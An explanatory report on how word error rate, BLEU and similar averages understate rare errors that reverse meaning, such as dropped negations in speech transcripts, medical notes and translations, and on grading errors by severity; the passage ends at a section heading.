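# Why average accuracy scores hide rare errors that reverse meaning, and how to score errors by consequence

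## How word error rate is computed, and why one lost "not" barely changes it

Word error rate (WER) is the standard measure of how accurately an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system turns speech into text. An evaluator has a person transcribe a recording, runs the system on the same recording, counts the words on which the two texts differ, and divides by the number of words in the human transcript. A lower rate is better. In 2005 good systems scored around 20 to 30%. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports that the leaders on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking, now score about 4.4%. Other fields use similar averages. Developers score translation systems by how many words their output shares with a human translation, and language models by the share of questions they answer correctly.

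These scores count mistakes without considering how each one changes the meaning. In conversations between young British men, Harrington and colleagues found that a recogniser turned "I did look at that" into "I didn't look at that". The result is grammatical and sounds much like the recording, but it states the opposite of what the man said. In WER it counts as one wrong word, just like a missing "the". Such an error hardly matters in a chat about hobbies, but police forces, probation services and hospitals are adopting the same technology.

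### Computing it by hand

The human transcript is the reference, and the system's output is the hypothesis. Before counting anything, a scoring program has to decide which word in one text corresponds to which word in the other. This pairing is the alignment. Once the words are paired, an error can take three forms. A substitution is a different word in the same place, a deletion is a reference word with no partner in the hypothesis, and an insertion is a hypothesis word with no partner in the reference. With S, D and I for the three counts and N for the number of words in the reference,

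$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Take a ten-word sentence and two faulty transcripts of it:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | um | the | patient | should | not | take | the | blue | tablets | today |
| Transcript 1 | – | the | patient | should | not | take | the | blue | tablets | today |
| Transcript 2 | um | the | patient | should | – | take | the | blue | tablets | today |

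Each transcript has only one error, a deletion, so each scores 1/10, or 10%. The first deletion arguably improves the original, but the second turns an instruction to a nurse not to give the tablets into an instruction to give them.

When a sentence can be aligned in more than one way, the usual rule is to choose the alignment with the fewest edits. NIST, the US standards institute, distributes a scoring program called sclite that does this with slightly uneven penalties: 0 for a match, 3 for an insertion or a deletion, and 4 for a substitution. A substitution therefore has a lower penalty than a deletion plus an insertion, so the program pairs words up where it can. These penalties are used only to choose the alignment. In the error rate itself, every word has a weight of 1 unless the evaluator turns on individual word weights.

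Several alignments can tie for the fewest errors. *A Text-to-Text Alignment Algorithm for Better Evaluation of Modern Speech Recognition Systems* (Borgholt, Havtorn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "some things are worth noting" transcribed as "something worth nothing period", where eleven different alignments reach the minimum of five errors. All eleven give the same WER, but they differ in which words they mark as wrong, so it is hard to tell what happened to a particular word.

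WER can also exceed 100%, because N is fixed but the number of insertions has no upper limit. *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy* (Sanders and Le, 2004) illustrates the arithmetic with "I want to recognize speech" heard as "I want to wreck a nice beach". This transcript has two substitutions and two insertions against five reference words, so its WER is 80%.

Most evaluators clean both texts before comparing them, a step called normalisation. The Open ASR Leaderboard strips punctuation and capitals, standardises spelling and numbers, and deletes filler words (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, *Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2025). These rules leave nine words in the reference above, so losing "um" no longer counts as an error, and losing "not" gives an error rate of 1/9, about 11%. But the rules exempt only fillers, so losing "blue" or "the" still raises the error rate as much as losing "not".

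### The two steps that hide the reversal

Word error rate (WER) counts every word error equally, however much it changes the meaning. *Semantic-WER* (Roy, 2021) gives an example in which a customer swears at someone in two words. One system transcribes the insult as "thank you", which gets "you" right and has a WER of 50%. Another transcribes it as "okay", which gets neither word right and has a WER of 100%. The first system gets the lower, and therefore better, score even though it turned an insult into thanks.

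Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a longer comparison in *SITAR*. In one 19-word text, dropping the "not" from "she will not attend the meeting" gives a WER of 5.3%. In another text, about a show that starts at eight, fillers, repeated words, a drawn-out "reaaally" and dropped punctuation raise the WER to 37.9% but leave the time of the show and the speaker's question intact. Normalisation would lower that figure, but the repeated words would still give the harmless transcript a higher WER than the one that wrongly has Maya attending the meeting.

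The second step is to divide the errors by the number of words, which evaluators usually do for a whole test set rather than a single sentence. *Beyond WER* (2026) sets out this calculation for recorded medical consultations. The lost "not" added ten percentage points to the WER of the ten-word sentence, but in a test set of 10,000 words it adds only 0.01 points, which disappears when the score is rounded to one decimal place.

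Dividing by the number of reference words only makes each error look small. It cannot change which of two systems ranks first on the same test, since both totals have the same divisor. Giving every error the same weight, however, can rank the wrong system first.

Plain accuracy, the share of items a system gets right, uses the same two steps. The evaluator gives each item one point or none, regardless of what a mistake on it would lead to, and divides the total by the number of items. Speech researchers sometimes report word accuracy, which *Too Good to Be True* (2026) defines as 1 minus WER. A language model's score on a 1,000-question test has the same structure, with questions in place of words.

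BLEU, a word-overlap score for translation that IBM researchers introduced in 2002, is more elaborate. It counts the runs of one, two, three and four words in the output that also occur in the reference, divides each count by the total number of runs of that length in the output, combines the four shares, and lowers the result if the output is too short. Suppose the tablet sentence is a reference translation and a system drops the "not". Every word in the output still matches, but one of its eight pairs, two of its seven triples and three of its six runs of four do not. BLEU comes to about 0.67 out of 1. If the system keeps the "not" and drops the second "the" instead, the number of broken runs is the same at every length, and BLEU is again about 0.67. The penalty for a lost word depends on its position in the sentence, not its meaning. BLEU also pools its counts over a full test set, so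 one lost "not" barely changes the score, just as with WER.

### Errors that reverse meaning

In this report, a reversal is an error that makes the text say the opposite of the original or point to the opposite action. Many reversals involve a negation cue, a word or part of a word that expresses negation, such as "not", "no", "never" or the "n't" in "didn't". A polarity flip is an error in which a cue is lost or added, turning an affirmed statement into a denied one or vice versa. Other reversals don't change the negation.

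| Kind of reversal | Original | After the error | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped negation | no fever | fever | 1 |
| Inserted negation | I was at home | I was not at home | 1 |
| Antonym | increase the dose | decrease the dose | 1 |
| Changed number or unit | her blood sugar is three | her blood sugar is thirteen | 1 |
| Changed time | take it before the scan | take it after the scan | 1 |
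| Swapped roles | the tenant owes the landlord | the landlord owes the tenant | 2 |

Only swapping the roles takes two word errors, and even that can take just one when a preposition marks the roles, as when "a loan to her brother" becomes "a loan from her brother". So nearly every kind of reversal can result from a single word error, the smallest error WER counts.

Numbers have no opposites, so in the number row a changed number counts as a reversal when it crosses a threshold that determines what someone does next. In the units British hospitals use, a patient with a blood sugar of three needs sugar, while a patient with a reading of thirteen may need insulin. Changing "depart at fifteen" to "depart at fifty", another example in *SITAR*, garbles a departure time but doesn't point to an opposite action.

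Whether an error reverses meaning is a separate question from how serious it is. *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (2026), a study of air-traffic control speech, includes the instruction "runway seven left", transcribed as "runway seven". The error doesn't reverse the instruction, but the transcript no longer identifies which of two parallel runways the controller meant. Lu and colleagues delete the "not" from "I am not worried about the price" in a request to book a particular flight. This reverses the statement, but the traveller still gets the right ticket. An error's severity is how bad it would be if nobody corrected it, and expressing that requires a grading scheme and severity weights.

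### Two systems in the wrong order

An invented example shows how counting every error equally affects a ranking. Two speech recognisers transcribe the same 10,000 words, which contain 200 negation cues. For simplicity, the only errors that reverse meaning in this example are lost cues.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 400 | 600 |
| WER | 4% | 6% |
| Reversals among the errors | 10 | 2 |

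System A's WER is two percentage points lower than System B's, which most buyers would call a clear margin, but A reverses the meaning five times as often. A's ten reversals add 0.1 points to its WER, and B's two add 0.02. The difference that might matter most to a hospital therefore narrows A's lead by only 0.08 points. Fixing all ten reversals would lower A's WER from 4.0% to 3.9%, the same gain as recovering ten missing instances of "the".

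If a third system dropped all 200 negation cues in the test and got every other word right, its WER would be 200/10,000, or 2%. That is much lower than the WER of A or B, but readers could not rely on its transcripts to tell what a speaker had denied.

Real systems may not behave like A and B. Those with fewer errors overall may well make fewer reversals too, and WER would then rank them correctly even though it doesn't count reversals separately. Finding out requires measuring how often each system reverses meaning, because a WER table is compatible with either situation.

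### The case for WER

WER remains in use despite decades of complaints, mostly for good reasons. It needs only a human transcript, which can be reused for every later system. Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2022), in *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition*, criticise WER for ignoring grammar and meaning but name simplicity as its main advantage. Nobody has to judge what a sentence means, so two laboratories with the same transcripts and the same cleaning rules get the same number. This let Srivastav and colleagues rank 86 systems from 26 organisations over 12 datasets, with scripts that anyone can rerun. If a score penalises a lost "not" more heavily, somebody has to decide how much more, and a vendor who chooses the weights can choose ones that favour its own system.

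WER is also the only measure used throughout the field's recent history, although the fall from 20–30% to under 5% combines results from different recordings, scored under different rules. NIST's *ASR Metrics* cautions that results from different NIST evaluations are not directly comparable, because transcript quality, test set selection and word-mapping rules differed. Such differences are too small to explain the long-term fall, but they might fully explain a one-point gap between two papers.

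Where error rates vary widely, WER does track usefulness. Sanders and Le analysed 533 telephone calls from 2000 and just over 1,200 from 2001, in which people planned air travel by talking to one of eight research systems. Average WER was 26% in the first year and 23% in the second. When WER was ten points higher, the share of calls that completed the task was about nine points lower in 2000 and about seven points lower in 2001. They also expected errors on airlines, dates and numbers to matter more, so they built a version of WER that gave such keywords extra weight. It predicted success no better than the plain version, which is a reason not to replace WER on intuition alone.

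There are two reasons to be cautious about this finding. First, differences in WER explained only 11 or 12% of the variation in completion from call to call. Second, callers could correct the system when it read out the wrong city. Sanders and Le think such repairs succeed more often when recognition is good across all words, which would explain why the overall rate did as well as the keyword rate. A clinician who reads a finished note a week later has no such chance to correct the system, so the finding probably holds for dialogue but is weaker evidence about documents.

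In the classic test of whether a lower WER means better understanding, Wang, Acero and Chelba of Microsoft Research used spoken requests for air-travel information (*Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, 2003). They kept the program that interpreted the requests fixed and changed only the recogniser's language model, which estimates which word sequences are likely. One model was a conventional trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, trained on 5,798 sentences. The other was the interpreting program's own model of flight requests, trained on about 1,700 labelled sentences. On 469 test sentences, they measured WER, how often the program mistook the type of request, and the error rate on "slots", which are details such as departure city and arrival city. They then repeated the test with a slower recogniser better matched to the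 recordings.

| Recogniser | Language model | WER | Request type wrong | Slot errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Trigram | 8.2% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Commercial | Understanding model | 12.0% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| Better matched | Trigram | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Better matched | Understanding model | 7.6% | 3.8% | 8.8% |

With the commercial recogniser, the understanding model got 46% more words wrong than the trigram model but scored better on both measures of understanding. For example, it transcribed "a flight that flies from Memphis" as "a flight the flights from Memphis", but the errors didn't matter because the city was still correct. The trigram model transcribed "cities for Alaska airlines" as "cities for last the airlines", losing the airline's name, which the request depended on. Word error rate treats these mistakes as equal because it gives every word error the same weight.

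The 2003 result is limited evidence today because the recognisers are long obsolete, the subject was narrow, and the winning model had the advantage of being built for the program that read its output. With the better recogniser, the gap in slot errors also shrank to 9.0% against 8.8%, too small a difference to rely on with 469 sentences. Wang and colleagues suggested that slot errors follow WER more closely when WER is low, which is a point in WER's favour. But the gap in request-type errors remained (6.8% against 3.8%). The slot error rate also counts every slot error equally, so the study bears on understanding in general and only indirectly on reversals. It still shows that a system can do its job better despite a clearly higher WER.

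The two older studies are reasonably consistent. The calls in Sanders and Le ranged from perfect recognition to more than half the words wrong, and WER was informative over that range. Wang and colleagues compared systems less than four points apart, where the order could flip. Today's leading systems are much closer. In March 2026 the top ten on the Open ASR Leaderboard ran from 5.42% to 6.05%, and first and second place were 0.05 points apart, or roughly five words in every 10,000. Over 10,000 words, a system could lose ten more negations than its nearest rival and still finish ahead if it correctly transcribed sixteen more instances of "the".

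## How often speech and translation systems reverse meaning, and what follows

A speech recogniser could be bad at negation in two ways. It might mishear words like "not" more often than other words, which would give engineers a specific fault to repair. Or it might mishear them about as often as other words, but do more harm because losing a "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. In that case, the fault lies with a score that treats "not" like any other word.

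### Do recognisers mishear negations more than other words?

Survey interviews are a good place to check because so many answers depend on a single "no" or "never". For *InterView-C*, Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues (2026) recorded 27 interviews in German. The interviewer and interviewee met as avatars in virtual reality, where the interviewer read out a questionnaire about work, income, family and personality. Each person's headset recorded separately, giving 54 recordings. Five annotators corrected automatic transcripts against the audio to produce a reference transcript of 57,347 words, and the team tested nine open-weight speech recognisers, which anyone can download and run. They measured word error rate (WER) and also recall for negation cues and for number words, which is the share of each in the reference that a recogniser got right.

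These recall figures are not directly comparable with WER, which also counts inserted words. Subtracting the insertions leaves the share of reference words that the system dropped or replaced:

$$\frac{S + D}{N} = \text{WER} - \frac{I}{N}$$

For WhisperX, a version of OpenAI's Whisper that first splits the recording into stretches of speech, this is 8.0 − 1.4 = 6.6%. It got 93.2% of negation cues right, so it missed 6.8%. The same subtraction can be done for the other eight.

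| Recogniser | WER | All words missed | Negation cues missed | Number words missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhisperX | 8.0% | 6.6% | 6.8% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 10.4% | 8.4% | 9.2% | 15.5% |
| Voxtral Mini | 10.8% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 22.4% |
| Parakeet | 11.1% | 8.8% | 9.6% | 27.3% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 11.2% | 8.7% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Canary | 11.5% | 9.3% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| CrisperWhisper 2, on speech segments | 12.8% | 10.3% | 11.2% | 24.5% |
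| Whisper large-v3-turbo, on full recordings | 12.8% | 9.5% | 11.4% | 13.6% |
| Whisper large-v3, on full recordings | 44.5% | 27.8% | 23.9% | 38.1% |

Eight of the nine recognisers missed negation cues more often than words in general, but for five of those the difference is under one percentage point. Only Phi-4 and Canary stand out, missing cues about 1.4 times as often as the average word. Schrottenbacher and colleagues conclude that errors concentrate on short answers, number words and negation cues. This is clearly right for number words, which the recognisers missed between 1.4 and 3.1 times as often as other words, but the concentration is slight for negation cues. Most of these systems mishear "nicht" about as often as other words, and the error matters because losing "nicht" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

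Among the first six systems in the table, ranking by WER gives the same order as ranking by missed negations, apart from one tie. No pair among them matches the previous section's invented example, in which the system with the better WER reversed meaning five times as often. The rankings do not agree for number words. Parakeet and Canary are 0.4 points apart in WER, but Parakeet missed 27.3% of number words and Canary 17.9%. Whisper large-v3-turbo has a worse WER than either but missed only 13.6%. WER is therefore a poor basis for choosing a system to transcribe ages, doses or incomes.

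How a speech recogniser is run can affect its errors more than the choice of model. WhisperX uses the same model as the system in the last row of the table. Each full recording contains one speaker and is silent while the other person talks. On these recordings, Whisper large-v3 fell into repetition loops and inserted 24.5 long passages per hour, compared with 1.0 for WhisperX. The share of negations it missed rose from 6.8% to 23.9%.

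Small differences warrant caution. The annotators started from the output of an older recogniser, CrisperWhisper, so the reference may still contain errors that other systems share. Only one person corrected each recording, and two of the five annotators made noticeably fewer corrections than the rest. The interviewees were few and highly educated, and all the interviews were in German.

### From a missed cue to a reversed sentence

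The same team annotated negation in 1,422 sampled sentences and found 356 cue words among 12,745 words, or 2.8%. At that rate, a typical interview of about 1,700 words would contain nearly 50 cues, of which WhisperX would miss about three. Those misses account for only 0.19 of the 8.0 points of WER (2.8% of 6.8%). The estimate is rough because the sample left out most repeated questions, but the order of magnitude should hold.

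At that density, the whole corpus has around 1,600 negation cues. The team found no statistically significant difference in WER between Voxtral, Parakeet, Phi-4 and Canary, yet their shares of missed cues range from 9.6% to 13.0%, a difference of about 50 negations. Systems with similar WER may therefore differ in how often they miss negations, but errors cluster by speaker, so one or two difficult interviewees could account for much of the gap.

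Not every missed cue reverses a sentence. If a recogniser writes "nein" where the speaker used the colloquial "nee", plain word matching counts a missed cue even though the meaning is unchanged. If it drops a whole sentence, the reader loses information but doesn't get false information, and if it garbles the sentence, the reader may go back to the recording. The dangerous errors are fluent ones, such as "kein Auto" (no car) turning into "ein Auto" (a car). Cue recall also doesn't count negations that a system adds, like the "didn't" in the conversation that Harrington and colleagues studied, or words replaced by their antonyms. It is therefore a screening figure. The miss rate it gives could be well above or somewhat below the true rate of reversals, and only reading the errors would settle which.

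Accent probably contributes to reversals of meaning in English, where "did" and "didn't" differ by a weak sound at the end of the word. *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test*, a trade-press report on software that drafts medical notes, lists trouble with final sounds that affected negation among the typical errors on accented speech. However, most accent-related problems in that test led to missing information rather than false statements.

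Missing information was a larger problem than reversal in the German interviews too. Every system missed at least 13% of one-word lines, and most missed no more than 23%. These lines were mostly "ja", "nein" or a point on a rating scale. The systems that worked on stretches of speech missed at most 1% of lines with ten or more words. In a survey, the one-word lines are often the data, and the long ones are the interviewer reading out questions. Interviewers spoke 72% of the words, so WhisperX's pooled WER of 8.0% mostly measures how well it transcribed a script that the researchers already had. Its WER was 6.6% on the interviewers' recordings and 12.0% on the interviewees'.

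A lost "nein" leaves a visible gap after the question. In an older case, a short answer changed its function without leaving a gap. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that a Microsoft recogniser matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations, with a WER of 5.8% against their 5.9% on calls between strangers, and 11.0% against 11.3% on calls between friends and family. The recogniser and the professionals also made much the same kinds of error, except that the recogniser often wrote "uh-huh" where the speaker had said "uh".

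"Uh" signals that the speaker wants to keep talking, while "uh-huh" signals that the other person should go on. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, found that a speech recognizer confused the two 29 times in calls between strangers and 45 times in calls between friends and family, making this the most common substitution in both test sets. Professional transcribers made the same error four and five times. Each test set had more than 21,000 words, so the confusion added at most about 0.2 points to the recognizer's WER. It adds nothing if the scorer deletes both sounds as fillers.

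Xiong and colleagues suspected that the mistake came from the training data, in which hurried transcribers had labelled the two sounds inconsistently. Stolcke and Droppo suggested that people use tone and context to hear the difference, whereas the recogniser had no model of the dialogue. Both explanations could be true. Whether the mistake matters depends on who reads the transcript. In a record of a police interview, "uh-huh" after a question looks like a yes.

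This case also bears on whether negation is a special weakness. Stolcke and Droppo listed the ten most common substitutions, deletions and insertions for the machine and for the professionals, and none of the lists includes a negation cue. The words most often deleted were "I", "it", "a" and "and", partly because they are so common. Still, the pattern fits the German figures.

### From transcript to medical note

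Medicine has the best evidence on consequences, because clinicians can judge what an error would do to a patient. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. The software's drafts had 8,161 errors in 110,180 words, or 7.4 errors per 100 words. Two physicians marked an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through billing or litigation.

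| Version of the note | Errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software draft | 8,161 | 468 | 138 of 217 (63.6%) |
| After a professional transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor signed | 328 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

Only 5.7% of the errors in the drafts were clinically significant, but there were so many errors that nearly two thirds of the drafts had at least one significant error. The transcriptionists cut the total number of errors by 94% and the number of significant errors by 91%, so the significant errors were, if anything, slightly harder to catch. The doctors then cut the remaining significant errors by about half.

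The number of reversals among the 468 is unknown. Zhou and colleagues printed seven examples of significant errors, and three of them reverse the meaning: the software inserted a "no" before "distal biliary obstruction", turned "disagreed" into "did agree", and turned "inadequate evaluation" into "adequate evaluation". These examples were not a sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common reversals were. The classification also grouped negations with other very common words, which the team warned may have hidden how frequent negation errors were. The software is also a decade old, so the 7.4% is a poor guide to current products.

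Current products often replace dictation with an ambient scribe, which transcribes the consultation and passes the transcript to a language model that writes the note. The doctor sees a transcription error only after the model has turned it into tidy prose. *Beyond WER* mainly tests such a system under noise. The researchers added background noise to clean audio of 272 simulated consultations in English, about 52 hours in all. They ran both versions through the same pipeline, which used Whisper large-v3 for the transcript and a version of the language model Qwen3 for the note. Only the noise differed, so any change in the notes came from it.

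To score the notes, the team had GPT-5.2 split the human transcript of each consultation into single clinical facts, which physicians then corrected. GPT-5.2 compared each note with those facts and graded it from 1 to 5. The team called a note "unsafe" if it was graded 1 or 2, meaning its errors could plausibly raise the risk to the patient. The team also measured the negation error rate, which is the share of consultations whose transcript got the negation of any clinically relevant item wrong, such as "fever" for "no fever".

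The noise was either other people talking or steady ambient noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic. The ambient noise produced the surprising result. Speech was about 30 times as powerful as the mildest ambient noise (a 15-decibel difference) and about three times as powerful as the strongest (5 decibels). The results below are converted from percentages to numbers of consultations.

| Ambient noise | WER | Consultations with a negation mismatch | Consultations with an unsafe note |
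|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.54% | 52 | 37 |
| 15 decibels | 17.25% | 55 | 74 |
| 10 decibels | 18.02% | 71 | 70 |
| 5 decibels | 20.63% | 108 | 110 |

Mild noise raised WER by 0.71 points and doubled the number of unsafe notes, an increase too large to attribute to chance. The average grade fell only from 4.62 to 4.45, so averaging hid most of the change even though the score was built around safety.

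*Beyond WER* attributes the result to errors that invert clinical meaning but add little to WER, and gives lost negations as a leading example. Its own figures don't support that at the mildest noise level, where the number of consultations with a negation mismatch rose by three while the number with an unsafe note rose by 37. Between 15 and 10 decibels, mismatches rose by 16 and unsafe notes fell by four. The two rose together only at 5 decibels. The negation error rate is crude because it counts a consultation once however many negations went wrong. The increase of three is also a net figure, so some consultations may have lost a mismatch while others gained one. Still, such a small increase is weak evidence that negation drove the doubling.

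A more fitting measure from the same test is the number of notes with false critical safety flags, such as a warning sign the patient never had. Under mild noise, 120 of the 272 notes gained at least one false flag that was absent from the note made from clean audio. Only 55 consultations had a negation mismatch at that noise level, so at least 65 of the 120 notes gained their false flags some other way. Changed numbers and units may be responsible, or the language model may react unpredictably to small changes in a transcript. Running the pipeline on transcripts with harmless edits, such as altered punctuation, would show how often false flags appear when the meaning hasn't changed.

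The extra 0.71 points also matter, because they add about a dozen errors to the average consultation, which has about 1,700 words at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. That is only the net increase. Noise also changes which words are wrong, and WER stays the same when an error moves from one word to another.

Two features of the set-up limit what the results imply for other systems. First, the WER on clean audio was already 16.5%, or nearly 300 wrong words per consultation by the same estimate, and 37 notes were unsafe before anyone added noise. A recogniser with a third of those errors may or may not be less fragile. Second, physicians checked the list of facts, but GPT-5.2 graded the notes, and its grades fit poorly with the flags. The grading instructions reserve the lowest grade for errors such as invented safety-critical content. Yet 120 notes had a new false critical flag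 and only 74 were unsafe, so at least 46 notes with such a flag passed. Either the flags triggered too easily or GPT-5.2 graded too leniently. The comparison between clean and noisy audio still holds because the same grader marked both, but the absolute number of unsafe notes is doubtful.

The test also included a repair step. The language model checked the draft note in a second pass, and a simple program then deleted any quotation that did not appear word for word in the transcript. At 5 decibels of ambient noise, this reduced unsafe notes from 110 to 91. But lost negations are hard to catch this way because the error is already in the transcript. When one patient said "I don't see that larger circular rash", the recogniser dropped the "don't". A note that records the rash can therefore quote the transcript exactly and pass the check.

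Repetition offers more protection, because when patients mention a symptom twice or doctors repeat it back, a language model can use the second mention to correct the first. Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, planted errors in transcripts and found that this redundancy repaired 38.6% of them. Substitutions such as flipped negations were more likely to reach the note when nothing else in the conversation contradicted them. A symptom denied only once, in answer to a routine question, has no second mention to correct an error. Rabotin (2026) found that AI scribes also carried human interpreters' mistakes into the notes in simulated English and Spanish consultations.

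Language models can misinterpret a "not" even when it is transcribed correctly. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked recent models questions with and without a negation. The answer stayed the same in 37 to 71% of cases, depending on the model, as when a model answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" People seldom ask such questions, so we shouldn't expect the same rate in medical notes. But a language model could still reverse meaning in text it writes from a perfect transcript.

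### Translation

Languages express negation differently, so a translation system can't always translate it word for word. English uses a separate "not", while Turkish adds a syllable inside the verb, such as the "ma" in "seni unutmadım" ("I have not forgotten you"). In *It's not a Non-Issue*, Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) studied how negation affected systems entered in an annual news translation competition in 2018 and 2019. Human graders had scored the translations from 0 to 100, and the organisers had standardised the scores to correct for strict and generous graders.

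The team compared the winning system's scores on sentences with and without negation in 20 contests, each for one language direction and year. Negated sentences scored lower in 12 contests and higher in 8. The paper's abstract mentions quality reductions of more than 60%, but percentages mean little on this standardised scale, where zero is the average score. The largest percentage reduction, 69% for Turkish into English, is a fall from 0.045 overall to 0.014 for negated sentences, or about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap is larger for Lithuanian into English, where negated sentences scored 0.093 and the rest scored 0.262. For Finnish into English, the winner did better on negated sentences in both years.

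Their direct count of errors is more informative. They read translations of negated sentences from five languages and found a glaring mistake related to the negation in 17.2% of those from Turkish, 11.0% from Lithuanian, 8.3% from Russian, 7.5% from German and 2.7% from Finnish. In one Turkish example, advice not to run for office "if you can't take heat from voters" became a statement that "you're a candidate for state duty". Finnish may have had the fewest errors because it expresses negation with a separate verb that is easy to spot. Negated sentences were a minority of the test, so the Turkish errors affected about 3% of all sentences and the German ones about 1%. Many of the errors did not reverse the meaning. The count included negations attached to the wrong part of the sentence, and Hossain and colleagues describe outright contradictions as rare.

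They also tested whether automatic scores such as BLEU, which measures word overlap, become less trustworthy when a sentence contains a negation. For each language direction, they ranked the competing systems by BLEU and by the human grades, then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For Chinese into English, τ was 0.80 on sentences without negation and 0.47 on sentences with it, which means the two rankings agreed on 90% of pairs without negation and about 74% with it. For Russian into English, τ fell from 0.79 to 0.64.

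Part of that drop may be due to the smaller sample rather than to negation. Only 10 to 20% of the sentences in these tests contained a negation, and rankings based on a few hundred sentences are noisier than rankings based on well over a thousand. A fair comparison would use an equally small random set of sentences without negation. The pattern also had exceptions. From English into Chinese, for example, BLEU agreed with people slightly better on negated sentences, though poorly on both sets. How BLEU works is a stronger reason to doubt its scores on negated sentences than this result is.

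Those systems are long out of date, and current ones keep negation far more reliably, at least in simple sentences. In October 2026, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues tested six open models, all small by current standards, on translation between English and Vietnamese and from French and Chinese into English (*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, 2026). In one set of 2,400 translations of short negated sentences, a program that looked for negation words found none in 66. The researchers read the 49 of these that came from Chinese and found that 44 had kept the negation by using a word like "unclear" for "not clear". That leaves at most 22 real failures, or 0.9%.

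The models also did well on 216 longer sentences adapted from a standard translation test, though they made slightly more errors on negated sentences than on affirmative ones. Both sets are deliberately easy. The researchers were studying how models represent negation internally, so they excluded sentences in which it was unclear what the "not" applied to. The 0.9% is therefore not comparable with the 7.5% for the 2018 and 2019 systems on German news, although there has almost certainly been some improvement.

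Harder material still produces reversals. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) audited how leading models of the time translated Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Negation errors were more common among the major errors than among the minor ones, as one would expect of mistakes that change what a text teaches. Grok 4.3 made 13 major errors of negation or polarity, but it left out or cut short material 48 times. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) tested language models on translating and simplifying text between English and French, and classed six outputs as reversing the meaning. Its example replaces pneumonia with a urinary tract infection in a sentence about antibiotics. That error is serious but not a reversal, so the true number of reversals may be lower than six.

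## Grading errors by severity and combining the grades into a score

Some reversals are harmless and some serious errors don't reverse meaning, so a score that reflects consequences needs more than a count of reversals. Evaluators have to grade the severity of each error, assuming nobody corrects it, and then decide how to combine the grades.

### Writing a severity scale

A severity scale only makes sense for a stated use. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark the errors in machine translations of news. They dropped the grade "critical" from their scale because its definition often depends on context and they expected judgements about it to be highly subjective for general-purpose translation. Transius, a centre for legal translation at the University of Geneva, similarly notes that a wrong comma may be critical in a sensitive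 passage and insignificant elsewhere.

Once the use is fixed, the question to ask about each error is what a reader would do on the strength of the wrong text. An invented scale for letters from a hospital to a patient's family doctor might look like this:

| Grade | What the doctor would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | The same as with the correct text | "the" is missing |
| Moderate | Stop and check, or do without the information | A drug's name is garbled |
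| Serious | Act wrongly, with limited or reversible harm | "No allergy to penicillin" becomes "allergy to penicillin" |
| Critical | Act wrongly, with a risk of lasting harm or death | "Allergy to penicillin" becomes "no allergy to penicillin" |

The errors in the two allergy examples involve the same word but differ in severity. If the letter omits "no", the patient gets a different antibiotic, which may work less well, but if "no" is wrongly added, the patient may get penicillin and have a fatal reaction. A scale with a single grade for "negation error" would give both errors the same grade.

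Whether it is worse to hide a danger or to invent one depends on how the translation is used. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan, 2024) examines Google's English translations of Arabic tweets about mental health. One tweet meaning "I really want to commit suicide" became "I really don't want to commit suicide", because the writer had used the Arabic word for "no" as emphasis. For a program that screens tweets for people at risk, hiding the danger is worse, since nobody would follow up. But false alarms also do harm. The same system repeatedly turned a wish to die and "be released" into a wish to die and "kill you", which makes the writer look like a danger to others. *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation* (Al Sharou and Specia, 2022) recounts a 2017 case in which "good morning" in Arabic became "attack them" in Hebrew,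 and Israeli police arrested the Palestinian worker who had posted it.

Severity is easy to confuse with how often an error occurs and with how likely someone is to notice it. The definition of a critical error that Saadany and colleagues use includes all three: the translation deviates dangerously from the message, reads so fluently that someone who doesn't know Arabic can't spot the error, and recurs so consistently that it can skew a screening program. All three do affect the total harm:

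$$\text{harm} = \text{frequency} \times \text{chance that nobody notices} \times \text{severity}$$

An evaluator already measures frequency by counting errors, so giving common errors a higher severity grade would count frequency twice. The chance that a reader notices an error also needs a separate estimate. Suppose a garbled drug name and a fluent reversal of meaning would be equally bad if uncorrected, but readers catch nine in ten garbled names and only one in ten reversals. Each reversal then does nine times as much harm on average. The ratio depends on the readers. A doctor who remembers the consultation will catch more reversals than a colleague who opens the note a year later, but the severity of an uncaught error stays the same. If the evaluator counts errors in text that someone has already corrected, such as the signed notes that Zhou and colleagues examined, the count already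 excludes the errors that person caught.

### Translation: Multidimensional Quality Metrics

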